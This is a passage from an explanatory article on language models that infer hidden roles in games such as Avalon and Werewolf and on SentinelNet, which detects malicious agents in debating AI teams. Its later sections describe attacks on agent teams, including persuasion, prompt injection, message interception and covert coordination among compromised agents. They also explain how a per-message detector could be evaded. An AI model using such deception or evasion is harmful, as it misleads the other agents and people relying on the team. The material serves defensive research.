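| Language model with the constraint results | 12% | 70% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 69% |

The language model, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse than chance in Avalon. Part of the problem seems to have been that it failed to make full use of facts it already had. In another test, it took the viewpoint of the Mafia, who know everyone's role, but gave the true roles a probability of only 59%. In Avalon, from an ordinary player's viewpoint, giving it the constraint method's results didn't help. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, reached only 15% without those results.

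Nearly all of the success came from the hard constraints. Alone, they scored 56% in Avalon and 72% in Mafia, and the players' statements and votes added only a few points. In Mafia, soft constraints reduced the share of correct roles in the most probable assignment from 91% to 76%. This may be partly because the score gives an assertion the same weight whoever makes it, so a spy who claims to be Merlin raises the estimated probability that he is Merlin. Xu and colleagues prove that the method closely approximates strict logic when all assertions are true, but that condition fails in these games because some players lie.

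The evidence doesn't support their general conclusion that language models have a conceptual limitation that larger models will not overcome. None of the models they tested was trained to reason at length before answering. In Rahimirad and colleagues' games, DeepSeek-R1, which has such training but had no probability model to help it, won nearly as often as GRAIL.

### Training a model to infer roles

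A language model can also learn to infer roles through *reinforcement fine-tuning*, which rewards the model based on the results of its actions and makes highly rewarded responses more likely. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of reward is crucial.

Training first used the simplest reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and was unreliable. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but was only 0.25 over the whole run. In Werewolf, a version of Mafia, it reached 0.88 at one point and ended at 0.38. Winning depends on inferring roles, but also on speaking and voting well and on other players' mistakes. A model that identifies every spy can still lose, and the reward then discourages what it did right.

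The Assassin role was an exception, because a model that always played it improved steadily when rewarded only for winning. The Assassin's success depends heavily on identifying Merlin, so rewarding wins came close to rewarding correct inference. The model learned to say very little during the missions and concentrate on its final guess.

The researchers then rewarded correct inferences directly. Models read part of a game and predicted each player's side in Avalon, or which players were the werewolves in Werewolf:

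| Model | Avalon, early to late in training | Werewolf, early to late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |

The Avalon scores make the models look more skilled than they are, because most players are innocent. In a five-player game, a model that called everyone innocent would score 0.60. Some of the models did no better than this before training. Qwen2.5-7B improved the most with training.

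Training also changed how the model used additional evidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.58 at the first mission to 0.48 at the second and 0.41 at the third, although an ideal Bayesian predictor would not, on average, get worse with more information. After training, the model learned to benefit from later missions, scoring 0.71, 0.85 and 0.80.

Inferring roles was most useful when combined with persuasion. An untrained Qwen3-4B model's good team won 21% of Werewolf games. Prompting the model to plan how to influence others lowered the rate to 12%, but prompting it to infer roles as well raised the rate to 34%. A persuasive agent that misjudges players' roles can unite the group against an innocent player.

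Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained whole teams on both skills. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained good team won 72% to 96% of its 100 games against each of nine opponent models. But it scored only 0.52 to 0.64 for identifying werewolves, where 1 is perfect. A team can apparently win most of its games with rather imperfect beliefs if it coordinates its votes well, so win rates alone are a poor measure of how accurately a system detects adversaries.

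The same kind of training can help the adversary, much as a deception reward helped the red soldiers in Rescue the General. Zhang and colleagues rewarded five models for steering votes away from a hidden werewolf. All five improved, though some only slightly.

### How well do the models of 2026 do?

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of recent models, using five-player Avalon without special roles. One innocent player, the Investigator, sees the missions, votes and conversation and names the players it suspects. After training on example games, the small model Qwen3-8B outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 25 other games and matched Claude Opus 5.5.

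The small model had an advantage, because the same procedure produced both its training games and the test games. A program fixed the roles, teams, votes and mission results. Language models then wrote what each player said, following one of 37 assigned tactics, such as cherry-picking facts or inventing an accusation. A model trained on such games can learn patterns specific to the procedure as well as general signs of deception. Saad and colleagues also tested their trained models on 20 games between people, and all of them did better than the untrained Qwen3-8B. This is evidence that some of what the models learned carries over to human players, but it doesn't show that a small trained model beats the largest models in games between people.

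Large models can do very well in these generated games with enough guidance. To create the training examples, GPT-5.4 reasoned through every game twice, using two different methods and without seeing the true roles. In the final set of examples, chosen with the help of another model, GPT-5.4 correctly identified both adversaries by the end of 93.2% of the games. An Investigator guessing at random would be right one time in six, because there are six possible pairs among the four other players. The selection may have raised the 93.2% figure, but the result is still a large improvement over the models that gave Eve a 50% chance of being an adversary.

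*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models, ranging from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, by having them play six hidden-role games against one another. In most of the games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for a hidden opponent.

He and colleagues also found that a model can be much better or worse at detecting adversaries than at being one. They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess and are higher for stronger players. In The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, GPT-5-mini had the best score for finding spies, 1296, but only a middling score as a spy, 1076. It was good at keeping spies off the teams it proposed. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar score as a spy, 1050, but the worst score for finding them, 603.

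Public leaderboards show similar unevenness among larger models. *Game Arena* (2026) compares models at Werewolf and separates their results by role. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the best overall ratings and did well as both werewolves and villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the Seer, a villager who secretly learns other players' roles. They apparently had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, the best models notice when a player's votes don't match that player's public claims and use the mismatch to convince teammates.

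The top-ranked model changes often. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 narrowly overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in April. Such ratings only rank models against one another, so they don't measure how often a model would find an adversary it hasn't been told to expect. In all of these games, the players know that there are adversaries, and usually how many.

### Credit scores for teams of AI agents

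Language-model agents increasingly work on real tasks in teams, and an attacker may take control of some of them. These agents have no mission results to learn from, but they see one another's arguments. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) uses these arguments to find adversaries in teams that answer questions by debating them over several rounds.

SentinelNet gives some or all of the agents a detector, a small language model that assigns a credit score to each message. To train it, Feng and Pan simulated debates in which some agents argued for wrong answers. They then created more than 100,000 pairs of messages, one good and one misleading. The main part of the training loss is:

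loss = −ln σ(score of good message − score of misleading message)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 when the good message scores two points higher than the misleading one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training teaches the detector to rank good messages above misleading ones. A second term compares the good message with a reference answer, so that the detector doesn't reward arguments that are merely persuasive.

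During a debate, each protected agent does the following in every round:

1. It scores every agent's message, taking into account the question and a summary of the discussion so far.
2. It adds the k agents with the lowest scores to its own blacklist, where k is a number set in advance.
3. It ignores everyone on the blacklist for the rest of the debate and forms its next answer from the remaining messages.

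Each protected agent keeps its own blacklist, so an attacker has no central judge to take over. The checks add only about 5% to the length of a round.

Feng and Pan state that SentinelNet detects close to 100% of malicious agents within two debate rounds. Its results are weaker in their detailed comparison with other defenses, where its accuracy was 85.9% to 92.1%, depending on the type of question. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. SentinelNet was still clearly more accurate than the two rival defenses, which scored 68% to 73% and 74% to 79%.

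The main tests had three malicious agents among eight. As with Wald's test, a larger share of the accusations would be false if adversaries were rarer. With these error rates and one malicious agent in 100, about nine in ten accusations would be false. The blacklist has a similar problem, because it always blocks k agents in the first round, even if everyone is honest. It works best when someone knows roughly how many adversaries there are.

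Blocking agents improved the team's answers. Under a persuasion attack, accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% by the third, still below the 97% to 98% that teams reached without an attack.

### Does the detector recognize new attacks?

Feng and Pan trained the detector on three kinds of attack: persuasive arguments, manipulation of the communication network, and interception of messages. They then tested it on these and on three kinds that were not used in training, in which the attacker inserts malicious instructions into an agent's input, exploits biases in how agents reason, or adapts its misleading content to what the other agents say.

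| | Attacks used in training | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the team's accuracy by round 3 | 16 to 24 points | 9 to 14 points |
| Accuracy in round 3 | 90% to 94% | 83% to 88% |

The detector helped against new attacks, but less than against familiar ones. Feng and Pan describe the new attacks as stronger, which could explain the gap. However, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than the persuasion attack in the first round (74% accuracy compared with 70%) and more by the third (86% compared with 90%). This suggests that the detector's unfamiliarity with the new attacks was at least part of the reason.

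Even the new attacks may have been similar to the training data. In all six, the malicious agents try to make the team give a wrong answer to a question with a known correct answer. The detector learned to recognize poor answers rather than hostile intentions, so an honest agent that misunderstands the question may get a low score. The malicious agents in the DART simulation would presumably have scored well until they turned hostile.

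Feng and Pan did not test attackers that know about the detector. They argue that imitating the style of good answers would not be enough to evade it, because it responds to content, and that repeated checks would catch gradual manipulation. These arguments are plausible for an agent that has to defend a wrong answer, but they don't apply to one that can achieve its goal with true statements.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of teams of language-model agents. It describes cases in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false belief, and others in which harmless-looking pieces of text became harmful only in combination. A detector that scores one message at a time can easily miss both. Agreement among agents may also provide no independent evidence, because compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look normal, and honest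 agents can share a model or a poisoned source.

Yang and colleagues add that many tests keep the team's members and roles fixed, but real systems may create new agents or reassign tasks during the work. Such changes would also complicate a joint belief over roles. Eve is certainly innocent only if the group has exactly two adversaries throughout, which would not be true if an attacker took over another agent after the second mission.
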